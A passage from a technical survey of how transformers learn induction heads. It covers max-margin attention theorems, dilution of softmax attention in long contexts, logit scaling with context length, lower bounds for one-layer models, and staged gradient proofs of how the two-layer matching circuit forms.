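Gonon and colleagues study the direction on a task with much less symmetry. Each prompt contains T random Gaussian vectors, and the match is the vector x_j at a hidden position j. The query q is a noisy copy of x_j, with a correlation between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the main experiments. The target is the next vector, x_{j+1}, multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a little noise. The query and the context vectors have the same distribution, so only the correlation between q and x_j reveals the match. The model cannot memorize pairs because every prompt contains fresh vectors.

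Small transformers with the Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs solved this task with a previous-token head followed by an induction head. In a two-layer model with eight context vectors of 16 dimensions, no head stood out after 120 training steps. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, heads in the second attended to the token after the match, and the loss had dropped sharply. The same change occurred in models with up to 32 layers, though weaker correlations and longer contexts made it later and more gradual. One-layer models never solved the task. Some training settings also failed, but every successful run had high scores for both kinds of head. This regularity is partly due to the task's design, which removes the memorized associations that also reduce the loss in ordinary text.

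Gonon and colleagues tested whether the circuit depended on Gaussian data by freezing all the attention and feedforward layers of a trained model and training new input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with random labels, then repeated one of them and asked for its label. On characters held out from training, the model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation that training from scratch needed. It later reached 99%, which the model trained from scratch did not reach with the same amount of computation. The frozen layers can therefore match things other than Gaussian vectors, although the query in this test was an exact copy of one of only two candidates.

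The transformers' advantage over other architectures is more surprising. Gonon and colleagues trained a recurrent network (GRU), two state-space models (S4 and H3) and a convolutional model (Hyena) with similar parameter counts and computation per prediction. On an easy version of the task, the transformers reached the lowest possible error, 0.01, within 2,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, S4 was still at about 0.05, H3 and Hyena were above 0.1, and the GRU was between 0.2 and 0.4. Memory size is unlikely to explain the gap, because the whole context was only 128 numbers and each GRU layer could hold 208. H3 and Hyena were also designed with associative recall in mind, which suggests that finding a noisy match among continuous vectors is harder for them than finding an exact repeat of a token.

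### What the max-margin theorem assumes

For the proof, Gonon and colleagues simplify both the task and the model. The query exactly copies the match, and the target exactly copies the vector after it. The first layer is a frozen, perfect previous-token head, and the value matrix is fixed at the correct answer. Gradient descent changes only the merged key-query matrix and reduces the squared error on a finite set of n training prompts.

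Under the theorem's conditions, the direction of this matrix converges to the max-margin direction, and its size grows as

‖W(τ)‖ ≈ ½ ‖Ŵ‖ ln τ

where Ŵ is the max-margin matrix. The smallest margin on the training prompts therefore grows as ½ ln τ, as in the calculation with a single margin.

Some of the conditions concern the data. The correct output must not be a weighted average of the wrong ones; otherwise the head could produce it with finite weights, without finding the match. For Gaussian vectors, this holds almost surely if the dimension is at least T − 1. The differences between the wrong outputs and the correct one must also have positive inner products with each other, which is very likely once the dimension is large compared with log(nT). Under this second condition, every margin grows once the error is small. If it fails, the averaging effect in Huang and colleagues' analysis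 can keep raising the logit of a wrong token.

The theorem also assumes that training drives the loss to zero, so it does not show that training will succeed. Huang and colleagues prove that training succeeds on simpler data. Gonon and colleagues further assume that the relative sizes of certain terms in the gradient settle down, that interactions between support vectors don't turn the matrix away from its predicted direction, and that the support vectors come to account for nearly all of the remaining error. They checked these assumptions on one run, with eight prompts of four vectors in 16 dimensions, where the matrix's direction aligned closely with Ŵ over 40,000 steps.

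In other runs, the cosine similarity between the two directions generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, an angle of about 18 to 37 degrees. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether these runs were converging slowly or towards something else. This is hard to settle because, in the proof, W equals ½ ln τ times Ŵ plus a bounded remainder, so the angle shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln τ. Halving the angle requires squaring the number of steps, from 40,000 to 1.6 billion.

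Sharp attention on the training prompts also does not imply a general ability to match. The max-margin matrix is a sum of terms, each built from the query of one training prompt. With eight prompts in 16 dimensions, a new query at right angles to all eight training queries would give every token a logit of zero. The theorem explains how attention sharpens on prompts the model has already learned to solve, and the evidence for matching on new prompts comes from the experiments with full transformers.

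The squared error causes much of the difficulty. With a cross-entropy loss on the match position, the problem is convex, every step raises the margins, and Gonon and colleagues can adapt a known theorem about logistic regression. The matrix then grows as ‖Ŵ‖ ln τ, twice as fast as with squared error. They use squared error because the cross-entropy loss requires attention weights, which models without attention don't have.

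### Sharp attention without matching

Attention can also become sharp in models that never compare the query with the context. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved one of the earlier max-margin results, for a single attention layer that sorts inputs into two classes. A fixed vector v turns the head's output into a score, and the loss always falls as the score agrees more strongly with the label. The best token to attend to is therefore the one whose own score, vᵀx, agrees most with the label, whether or not that token resembles the query.

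*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyzes an even simpler selection rule. One trained vector p is the query for every sequence, and the head selects the token whose embedding has the largest inner product with p. If the direction of p converges, it converges to the max-margin direction for the selected tokens. The proof assumes that each sequence contains exactly one relevant token.

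In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026), there is no need for sharp attention at all. The model multiplies a trainable value matrix by the softmax of a trainable list of logits, and many different attention patterns can produce the same output. Let s_i be the attention weight on position i, and let u_i measure how far its value vector points in the direction that reduces the loss. Apart from a shared factor that shrinks with the error,

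change in u_i ∝ s_i

change in logit i ∝ s_i (u_i − ū)

where ū is the average of the u_i, weighted by attention. A position with an above-average value vector gains attention, and the extra attention makes its value vector improve faster. Under the logistic loss, a cross-entropy loss for two classes, this feedback drives the attention on one position to 1. If attention starts uniform, the winner is the position that happened to start with the largest u_i, so neither matching nor token identity decides the outcome.

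Under squared error, attention sharpens only partly in the model of Varre and colleagues, but Gonon and colleagues get unlimited sharpening from the same kind of loss. The value matrix explains the difference. A trainable value matrix can correct the output by itself, and the gradient disappears before attention puts all its weight on one token (becomes one-hot). When the value matrix is fixed and the correct output isn't an average of the wrong ones, attention has to remove all of the error.

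This tendency is a drawback when several tokens carry useful information. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the label, so spreading attention would have worked just as well. In a model with one softmax head, changing a single token could easily flip the prediction. Extra heads and layers reduced the problem because different heads concentrated on different tokens. Varre and colleagues also compared two seven-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight without making the weights sum to 1. The softmax model concentrated far more of its attention on single tokens. Some of this concentration was on attention sinks, so sharp attention is evidence of a match only if it lands on the right token.

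In *Scan and Snap*, Tian and colleagues found that attention sharpens during training but then stalls. They trained one attention layer and an output layer to predict the next token with a cross-entropy loss. Attention first moves away from common tokens, which appear before many different next tokens, and towards distinct tokens, which appear before only one. Among the distinct tokens, it then increasingly favours those that often occur with the query token. The attention logits depend on the query, but they store which tokens occurred with it in training. A token gets no advantage from being a repeat, so attention selects tokens by their learned identity.

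The updates to these logits scale with the prediction error. Tian and colleagues assume that the output layer learns much faster than attention, so in their analysis it soon removes most of that error. Attention then changes only logarithmically with time and looks frozen, with its weight still divided among several tokens. A faster output layer makes this happen earlier and leaves attention more spread out. They observed the same behaviour on synthetic data and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

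### Longer contexts dilute attention

Even a head that has learned a large margin can attend less sharply when the prompt gets longer. With a logit advantage of 9.1, a single match gets 90% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only about 0.9% among 1,000,000. Getting back to 90% requires an advantage of 16.0, an increase of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If margins grow as ½ ln τ, that increase takes a million times as many training steps.

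The dilution occurs only if matches make up a smaller fraction of the text as it gets longer. If one token in a hundred matches at every length, the total weight on matches stays the same, although each match gets a smaller share. A long document that keeps mentioning the same name is therefore much easier for a matching head than one that mentions it once near the beginning.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in any trained transformer of the usual kind, with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, the attention weight on every token approaches zero as the input gets longer. Such a model can only produce logits within a fixed range, however long the input is. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, the weight on any one of n tokens is at most exp(δ)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

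The context length at which the theorem rules out sharp attention depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and measured an average δ of 5.7 across its heads. At that value, no token can receive more than about 7% of the attention. The largest δ was 14.8, which allows more than 99% on one token at this length and 72% among a million tokens. The theorem therefore rules out a sharp lookup of a single token at 4,000 tokens for a head with the average δ, but permits one in much longer contexts for the heads with the largest δ.

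Veličković and colleagues show that δ is at most proportional to the product of the largest stretching factors of the query and key matrices, multiplied by the lengths of the token vectors. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before attention, fixes those lengths, so raising the limit on δ requires larger weights in the query and key matrices.

They also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The task is to find a maximum instead of a match, but both require the softmax to pick one item out of many.

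Lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax, sharpens the attention. At a temperature of zero, all the attention goes to the item with the highest logit. This fails when the right item doesn't have the highest logit, which happened more often on large sets. Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature by an amount that depended on how spread out the attention was. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384, so most of the drop in accuracy on large sets remained. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the same adjustment helped on most of 30 algorithmic tasks.

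### Scaling the logits with context length

Another approach multiplies the logits by a factor β that grows with the context length n. Several language models do this, and so does *TabICLv2* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables. *SharpDraft* (2026) applies the idea to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It scales the queries so that the highest-scoring tokens keep roughly the same total attention as the context grows.

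Theorists disagree about how fast β should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study tokens of length 1 that all have the same inner product ρ with each other. Each token's logit is β with itself and ρβ with every other token, so its own copy acts as a single match with an advantage of (1 − ρ)β. That advantage has to offset ln n, the rarity term from the concentration formula, so the critical value is

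β = ln n / (1 − ρ)

If β is a fixed fraction of this value, attention becomes uniform as n grows. If it is a fixed multiple above 1, each token attends only to itself, and at the critical value each token puts half of its weight on itself. Chen and colleagues regard very sharp attention as a failure because, in their model, it stops tokens from exchanging information. The same sharpness would be useful for a head that has to retrieve one earlier token.

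Other assumptions give other rates. If the logits are independent Gaussians, the highest one already rises with n, and Chen and colleagues show that the critical factor is then of order √(ln n). YaRN, a method for extending the context of trained models, uses a factor that grows as (ln n)².

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain these differences by counting close competitors, since β has to be larger when there are many of them. Let N(t) be the number of tokens, including the top one, whose logits are within t of the highest. Once the logits are multiplied by β, each of these tokens has at least exp(−βt) times the top token's weight, so together they can outweigh it unless β exceeds ln N(t)/t. The critical β is the largest value of this ratio over all t. In Chen and colleagues' arrangement, every competitor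 has the same gap, 1 − ρ, which gives ln n/(1 − ρ) again.

Hayase and Karakida tested this with factors of the form (ln n)^ξ on Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on windows of 8,192 tokens. The model uses ξ = 1 by default, but it predicted best with ξ at about 2.5 for windows of 16,384 tokens and about 2.0 for 32,768. The estimates from the gaps between its logits were about 2.3 and 1.75. Hayase and Karakida also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a separate trainable factor for each position. Those factors grew with an exponent between 0.35 and 0.46, while the estimates from the logits were 0.52 to 0.69. In both models, counting competitors correctly indicated whether ξ should be above or below 1, but it gave only a rough value.

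The analysis left out the 3% to 9% of cases where two tokens tied exactly for the highest logit. Such ties matter for a matching head because identical matches can have equal logits, which no multiplier can separate. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives the critical scale from a probability model of the keys and finds that it depends on how dense the keys are near the query. Hayase and Karakida take a trained model's logits as given and describe predicting them from the data and the training process as an open problem.

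## How two layers build a match between them

In the sequence "A B … A", the token to copy is B, but the vector for B contains no information about A. A key-query matrix could store the pair in its weights, but this doesn't help if a different token follows A in every sequence.

The circuit described earlier solves this with a previous-token head in the first layer, which records each token's predecessor. Position i then holds two token vectors:

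position i: (own token sᵢ, predecessor sᵢ₋₁)

The second layer then applies the token-match feature to the query's own token and each key's predecessor.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can build this match without a feedforward network. The first layer's logits can depend on position alone, and the second layer's on token similarity alone. Training therefore has to find both the positional pattern and the similarity pattern, and each is of little use without the other.

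### How large a single layer would have to be

One layer could in principle copy the whole context into the final position and leave the lookup to the computation after attention, but this needs about as much space as the context itself. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that no single layer can solve the task with much less.

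The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A layer's size here is the number of heads times the dimension of the token vectors times the number of bits in each coordinate. For a context of N tokens, a single layer can solve the task only if its size is at least proportional to N. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads and dimensions and about log N bits per coordinate, as long as there are no more than N distinct tokens.

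The proof uses a communication game. Alice has a string of L bits, and Bob has the index of one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then state that bit's value. Since Alice doesn't know the index, her message has to preserve all L bits.

A transformer that solves the lookup task would give them a way to play. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob fills the places in between, with "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 before all the others, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the middle one, they get

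0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The correct output at the last position is the token after the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.

The query token is always "?", so Alice can compute the exponential of the logit at each of her positions without knowing what Bob wrote. A head's output is one sum over positions divided by another, so for each head Alice only has to send the total of her exponentials and the weighted average of her value vectors. Bob combines these with his own terms to compute the answer. The message's length is proportional to the layer's size, so the size must be at least proportional to L, which is about half of N.

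The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can depend on the token Bob put before it, so Alice can no longer compute her sums alone.

This bound describes how a single layer's size must grow with the context, and a layer of ordinary size can far exceed it. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer solution for a context of a few thousand tokens. Bietti and colleagues nevertheless found that one layer did much worse than two on sequences of only 256 letters. Their two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of the output letters correctly when the trigger letters were fixed and 95% when they varied, counting only triggers that had already appeared once. The one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

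With that experiment's 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers, one head has a size of 4,096, which the bound allows, so the failure must have some other cause. Bietti and colleagues suggest that one layer fails because the answer depends on three tokens jointly, while one attention layer compares tokens in pairs.

### Matching on several tokens at once

A single matching predecessor is often weak evidence about what comes next, and a match on the last r tokens is stronger evidence. One earlier construction finds such matches with r heads in the first layer, each copying the token at a different distance. Another uses three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any r.

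For r = 2, the first-layer head gives a quarter of its attention to the previous token and three quarters to the one before that. After "the cat", the record is ¼ cat + ¾ the, and after "cat the" it is ¼ the + ¾ cat. Because the weights are unequal, one average can record both tokens and their order. In general, the weight triples with each step back.

The query position needs a slightly different record. The model has to match the last two tokens including the query, but the first-layer head recorded only the two tokens before it. A feedforward network between the layers corrects this. The oldest token always holds more than two thirds of the record's weight, so the network can isolate it with a threshold. The network then subtracts that token, adds the query's own token and rescales the result. The second layer compares the two kinds of record by cosine similarity, which is 1 only if all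 r tokens match in order.

This saves heads but requires very large logits. If an earlier passage differs from the current one only in its most recent token, and no token repeats within either passage, the similarity falls short of 1 by 1/10 for r = 2, by 1/91 for r = 3 and by 1/7,381 for r = 5. If one position in a hundred matches and the rest are near misses of this kind, the head needs a logit advantage of about 9.2 to give the match 99% of the attention, as calculated earlier. It would therefore have to multiply the similarities by about 92 for r = 2 and by about 68,000 for r = 5. The theorem's precision requirement also grows with r.

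The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but trained models seem to use this kind of weighting. On sequences in which each token depended on the previous three, the first layer of a two-layer, single-head transformer gave increasing attention to the tokens one, two and three steps back, and almost none to earlier tokens.

### Three gradient steps, starting at the output

Bietti and colleagues gave an early explanation of how gradients could produce the two-layer circuit. Their proof uses a simplified version of their Shakespeare-like data. Each sequence has N tokens from a vocabulary of K. One token, the trigger, appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The token after its first appearance is the answer, and the remaining tokens are random.

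The model has two layers with one head each. Its token vectors, position vectors and value matrices are random and stay frozen. Multiplying a token vector by a random matrix gives a new vector almost at right angles to the original. The first layer can therefore add a record of "A" to a position, and that record stays distinguishable from an "A" that is actually there.

Training changes three matrices, which Bietti and colleagues treat as associative memories. If the input vectors uᵢ and the output vectors vⱼ are nearly orthonormal, the matrix

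W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

stores the strength αᵢⱼ of the association between each input and output, and vⱼᵀWuᵢ recovers it. Gradient descent produces such sums naturally. For a simple classifier with fixed embeddings, the gradient is a sum of products of output and input vectors, each weighted by the error in a predicted probability.

Every matrix starts at zero and takes one gradient step on the population loss, beginning with the second layer's output matrix, which turns attended tokens into predictions. Attention is uniform at this point, so the head outputs an average over the entire context. The answer always appears in that context, while any other token appears only by chance. Averaged over many sequences, this small difference in frequency is enough for the matrix to associate each token with itself as a prediction. Accuracy hardly improves, because the model still can't distinguish the answer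 from the other tokens in the context.

The key-query matrix of the second layer learns next. More attention on the answer would now reduce the loss, but the previous-token head does not exist yet. The first layer still averages over all the tokens so far, and the trigger makes up a small part of that average. With 100 tokens and the answer at position 50, the trigger makes up 2% of the first-layer average at the answer's position and about 0.7% on average across all positions. Because of this difference, the gradient associates the trigger, as the query, with the trigger's contribution to the keys. Across all possible triggers, these associations add up to the token-match feature.

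The last step changes the key-query matrix of the first layer. The second-layer head now gives more weight to every position from the first trigger onwards, because the average at each of these positions includes the trigger. The loss would fall if the trigger had more weight in the average at the answer's position than in the others, and the trigger is always one step before the answer. So the gradient step raises the first-layer logit from each position t to position t − 1. With a large enough step size, the first layer's attention then concentrates on the previous token and the second layer's on the answer.

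This explains where the learning signal comes from at each step, but it is far from a convergence theorem. Bietti and colleagues call their statement informal. Their argument replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation in the last step and gives no bound on the final loss. In the second step, the useful signal is of order 1/N and the noise bound is of order N/K, so the vocabulary size K must be much larger than N². Their experiments used 65 letters and sequences of 256, so the vocabulary was much smaller than N². The circuit formed anyway, so the noise bound, which they describe as crude, is probably much too pessimistic.

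### Finding each token's parent

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves convergence for a broader task. A graph, the same for every sequence, assigns each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence has its own random table π of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of each token given the token at the parent position. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what follows it under π. If each position's parent is the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and the solution is an ordinary induction head. If only every second position has a parent, the data take the form of labelled examples.

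They began by training a two-layer model in which each layer writes its output into new coordinates. With 10 possible tokens and contexts of 20, almost all the weights outside three blocks stayed small. The proof keeps these blocks and sets all other weights to zero. The first block is an N × N matrix of the first layer's logits between positions, and it starts at zero. The second is a K × K matrix of the second layer's logits between tokens, and it starts at β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is small and positive. The third copies the attended token to the output and stays fixed.

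Training has two stages. Gradient descent first changes only the first layer. Apart from a common factor, an adjustment for the softmax and a small error, the push on the logit from position i to position j is

g(i, j) = E[ π(sᵢ | sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ) ] − 1

where μ(sᵢ) is the overall frequency of the token sᵢ in that sequence's chain. The ratio compares how often sᵢ follows sⱼ with how often it occurs in general.

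This formula reflects how the first layer's attention affects the loss. When position i attends more to position j in the first layer, the record at i contains more of sⱼ. Because β₀ is positive, the second layer attends slightly more to positions whose records contain the query token. So if the query is the same token as sⱼ, position i receives more attention and the model assigns sᵢ a higher probability. That reduces the loss if sᵢ is likely to follow sⱼ.

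When j is the parent of i, g(i, j) equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of dependence that is zero if they are independent. Other positions give a smaller value because of the data processing inequality. A grandparent, for instance, influences a token only through the parent, so it can't carry more information about the token than the parent does.

As an example, suppose the sequences come from two-letter Markov chains. In half of the sequences, each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Then g is 0.64 for the previous letter, 0 for the letter two back and 0.41 for the letter three back. It is 0 for the letter two back because the two kinds of sequence make equal and opposite contributions. The logit for the previous letter grows fastest, so the softmax comes to give that letter nearly all of the attention.

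In the second stage, the first layer stays frozen while the second layer's matrix grows in the direction of the identity minus its average until the logit advantage is of order log N. Deng and colleagues found the same direction for a single layer.

For a Markov chain, the theorem guarantees that each position with a parent gives that parent at least 1 − O(1/N) of its first-layer attention. The loss exceeds its minimum by at most about log N / N^(cγ), where c is an unspecified constant and γ measures how far the transition probabilities are from zero and how strongly they depend on the parent. The second layer estimates π by averaging over all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the query token. The guarantee also holds for new transition tables, as long as none of their probabilities is too close to zero.

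The context length must be at least polynomially larger than the vocabulary size, whereas the argument of Bietti and colleagues requires a vocabulary much larger than the context length. In both models, the first layer learns a separate logit for every pair of positions, so it has to learn to attend one step back separately at each position, and nothing it learns applies to positions beyond the training length.

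The proof requires the weak match at the start because the first-layer gradient is proportional to β₀. If β₀ were zero, the second layer would attend uniformly whatever the first layer recorded, and the first stage would never begin. The proof therefore shows how a slight preference for matching tokens leads to a previous-token head, but not where that preference comes from.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* includes a similar two-stage proof for Markov chains. The proof uses one positional logit per distance, so the rule is the same at every position. It assumes the feedforward network already works, and it does not cover the longer matches that the paper's construction can represent.

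### Choosing which tokens to match

When a token has several parents, a single record of the previous token is not enough. Nichani and colleagues observed that in trained models each parent had its own first-layer head, but they did not prove that training produces this arrangement. Heads that start out identical receive identical gradients, so something else has to make them specialize.

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) analyze this case under a particular starting condition. In their data, each token depends on the tokens at n fixed distances before it. The transition probabilities again change from one sequence to the next.

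Their model has three parts. The copier is a first layer of M heads that look back over the previous M tokens, with logits that depend only on distance. The selector is a feedforward network with normalization, which gives a weight p_S to every set S of distances up to some maximum size. These weights sum to 1. The classifier is a second attention layer with one trainable number, a. If each copier head attends to its own distance, the classifier's logit for position i is

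ℓᵢ = a · Σ p_S · 1{the tokens at distances S before i match those before the token to be predicted}

Depending on the selector, the second layer can therefore match on the previous token, the token two back, both together, or a mixture of such patterns.

Training starts with the selector, while a is so small that the second layer's attention is nearly uniform. One set soon dominates, because the ratio of its weight to any other grows exponentially. The winner is the set with the highest score

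I(S) = E[ ( Σₓ P(x | Z_S)² / P(x) − 1 ) · P(Z_S) ]

where Z_S stands for the tokens at the distances in S, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. The bracket measures how much these tokens reveal about the next one. The factor P(Z_S) is the probability of the particular pattern, and it acts as a penalty on large sets, since longer patterns recur less often.

A small example with the letters A and B shows what the selector chooses. Each letter either repeats the letter two back or is its opposite, and the probability of repeating depends on the previous letter. Half of the sequences swap the probabilities of repeating and not repeating, so the model has to work out the rule from the context. Let M = 3, and let the selector use sets of at most two distances. The scores follow from the formula:

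| Chance of repeating the letter two back, if the previous letter is A or B | Score: two back | Score: previous and two back | Score: three back | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 | two back |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | previous and two back |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | three back |

In the first row, the previous letter does affect the outcome, but including it would halve the number of matching positions, and the extra information doesn't make up for the lost matches. In the second row, neither letter is informative by itself, so the selector uses both.

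In the last row, the selector picks a letter that isn't a parent. The rule tends to produce sequences that repeat every three letters, such as A B B A B B, so the letter three positions back is a good predictor. A one-letter pattern also recurs about twice as often as a two-letter one. Chen and colleagues note that the selector can pick tokens that aren't parents, but that it always picks the parent if each token has only one.

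This choice can make predictions worse in a long context, where even two-letter patterns recur many times. With the probabilities in the last row, matching on both parents would reduce the cross-entropy loss to about 0.33, but matching on only the letter three back leaves it at about 0.47. The theorem guarantees convergence to a particular matching rule, but that rule may not be the best one.

After the selector, training moves on to the copier. Each head whose distance belongs to the chosen set puts more and more of its attention on that distance. The last stage increases a, which brings the head's output closer to an average over all the tokens that followed the chosen pattern. The proof tracks a until it reaches (ln N)/8. For a context of a million tokens, that gives a logit advantage of only 1.7. If half the positions matched, they would receive about 85% of the attention.

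In the starting condition, each head already favors one distance, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. With three heads, however, their formula requires each one to start with about 99% of its attention on its assigned distance. The copier is almost finished before training begins, so the theorem explains much more about how a model selects among copied tokens than about how it learns to copy them.

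### What staged training leaves unexplained

The proofs train the parts of the circuit in different orders, and each supplies a different starting point.

| Proof | Order of training | What is in place at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Output matrix, second attention layer, first attention layer | Random frozen embeddings and value matrices |
| Nichani and colleagues | First attention layer, second attention layer | A weak token match in the second layer and a fixed output |
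| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | First attention layer, second attention layer | A correct feedforward network and a fixed output |
| Chen and colleagues | Feedforward network, first attention layer, second attention layer | First-layer heads already close to their assigned distances and a fixed output |

All of these orders lead to some form of induction head, so we can't use the order in a proof to predict the order in ordinary training. A part of the circuit receives a useful gradient only if the other parts already pass on some signal. Each proof starts from a point that provides this signal and uses a training order that keeps the calculation manageable.

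Bietti and colleagues tested their proposed order of learning by freezing different matrices for the first 300 training steps. The output matrix learned the right associations even while attention was random. The key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The second layer's key-query matrix learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first layer's did with the second frozen. These results support the proposed order for their data and model. But training the two attention layers together worked better than training either alone, possibly because progress in one helped the other. A proof that trains the matrices in separate stages leaves out this kind of feedback.

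Freezing also fixes what the selector learns early in training. The selector in *Unveiling Induction Heads* penalizes long patterns because it trains while attention is nearly uniform, when a pattern that recurs often has more influence on the output. Once attention is sharp, the softmax divides it among the available matches, so a pattern's rarity should matter much less. In the last row of the letter example, further training of the selector might favour the two parents. The theorem doesn't show whether this would happen, because the selector is frozen by then.

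The staged theorems also don't predict when the whole circuit will appear. Each stage has its own learning rate and length, so the theorems bound how long each part takes to train while the others stay fixed. Chen and colleagues argue that the stages should also emerge when all the parts train at once, because the selector converges exponentially, the copier polynomially and the classifier only logarithmically. They support this with experiments on simultaneous training, but they derived each rate with the other parts frozen.

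More recent work sometimes avoids the problem by training only one layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, in which it repeatedly looks up the edges that leave the current node of a graph. The first layer copies each token's predecessor and stays fixed. Training changes only the matching in the second layer, which uses linear attention instead of softmax. They also describe deeper models that look further ahead in the graph, but construct those weights by hand.

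All of these training proofs assume a division of labour between the layers. The first layer's logits depend only on position, and the second layer compares only tokens, so the proofs don't show that gradient descent can find this arrangement. The best evidence that it can comes from Nichani and colleagues' experiments with the full two-layer model. Any block of the attention matrices could have grown during training, but only the positional block in the first layer and the token-match block in the second did.

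## The order, speed and abruptness of formation

When all parts of the circuit train together, the gradient for each part changes as the others grow. Muşat and colleagues made this interaction tractable to analyze by proving that, on suitable data, training changes a two-layer transformer's weights along only 19 directions, however many weights there are.

Their prompts contain N pairs of an item and a label, followed by a repeat of one item, and the model has to output that item's label. Every prompt uses new random vectors for the items, labels and positions. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, so the first layer can learn which item belongs to which label. The model has two layers with one head each, merged key-query matrices and an output matrix, but no trainable value matrices. Each layer writes its output into new coordinates. With vectors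 of D dimensions, the model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32.

### Why the match must be a multiple of the identity

The proof uses the same symmetry argument as the one-layer nearest-neighbour proof of Li, Cao and colleagues: rotating all the items and labels together leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For any block G of the gradient that compares items or labels with each other, this means

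G = E G Eᵀ for every rotation or reflection E

Only multiples of the identity satisfy this condition. If E reverses the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that row and column of G change sign. The condition also requires them to stay the same, so they must be zero. If E swaps two coordinates, their diagonal entries trade places, so those entries must be equal.

Blocks that compare an item with a position are zero, because item and position vectors can rotate independently. Reversing the sign of every position vector while leaving the items unchanged turns such a block into its own negative. Blocks that compare two positions can contain the identity and the matrix M, which swaps the two halves of a position vector.

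All weights start at zero, which fits this pattern, and each gradient step on the population loss adds an update of the same form. The weights therefore keep the pattern throughout training, with three free parameters in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output matrix.

This makes the block that compares the query with each position's record of its predecessor a multiple of the identity. Training can only strengthen the match equally for all items, so the match also works for items that never appeared in training. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the match extends only to the K features used in training. The difference comes from the data, since Muşat and colleagues draw fresh vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. A fixed vocabulary or a finite set of prompts would break this rotational symmetry, and the argument would no longer apply.

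In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it in the first layer.
- β controls how strongly the query attends to positions whose record contains the same item.
- γ controls how strongly the model outputs the label that the second layer retrieves.

Together these three numbers form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only them and kept the other sixteen at zero, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly earlier. They found a similar structure in a more standard two-layer transformer with a fixed vocabulary of 32 tokens, random starting weights and separate query and key matrices, so the circuit doesn't seem to depend on the exact assumptions of the proof.

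### Output first, then the match, then the previous token

The theorem about timing makes the stronger assumption that training changes only α, β and γ. They start at zero and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The item, label and position vectors are orthonormal, and no token can attend to itself. The query always repeats the last item, but the head still can't find the label by its position because the position vectors are random.

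A number "emerges" when it first reaches ½. Muşat and colleagues prove that γ emerges first, after a time of order N, and that β and then α emerge after times of order N².

Two attention weights explain these times. Let w be the first-layer attention from the correct label to its item, and let p be the second-layer attention from the query to the correct label:

w = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

p = e^(βw) / (e^(βw) + 2N − 1)

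At the start, w is 1/(2N − 1) and p is 1/(2N). As in the first gradient step of Bietti and colleagues, the second layer's plain average contains a little of the correct answer, so passing some of that average to the output already lowers the loss. The effect is of order 1/N. Early in training, γ grows at the rate (1 − γ)/N and reaches ½ at time 0.69N, approximately.

Once γ is positive, attending more to the correct label helps too, and the untrained first layer's average provides a faint record of the item to match against. The equations of Muşat and colleagues give

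dβ/dt ≈ 2γ · w · p

as long as p is small. Both w and p are about 1/(2N), because the record is faint and the correct label gets little attention. Their product gives a rate of order 1/N² and a time of order N².

The first layer's equation is

dα/dt = β(1 − w) · dβ/dt

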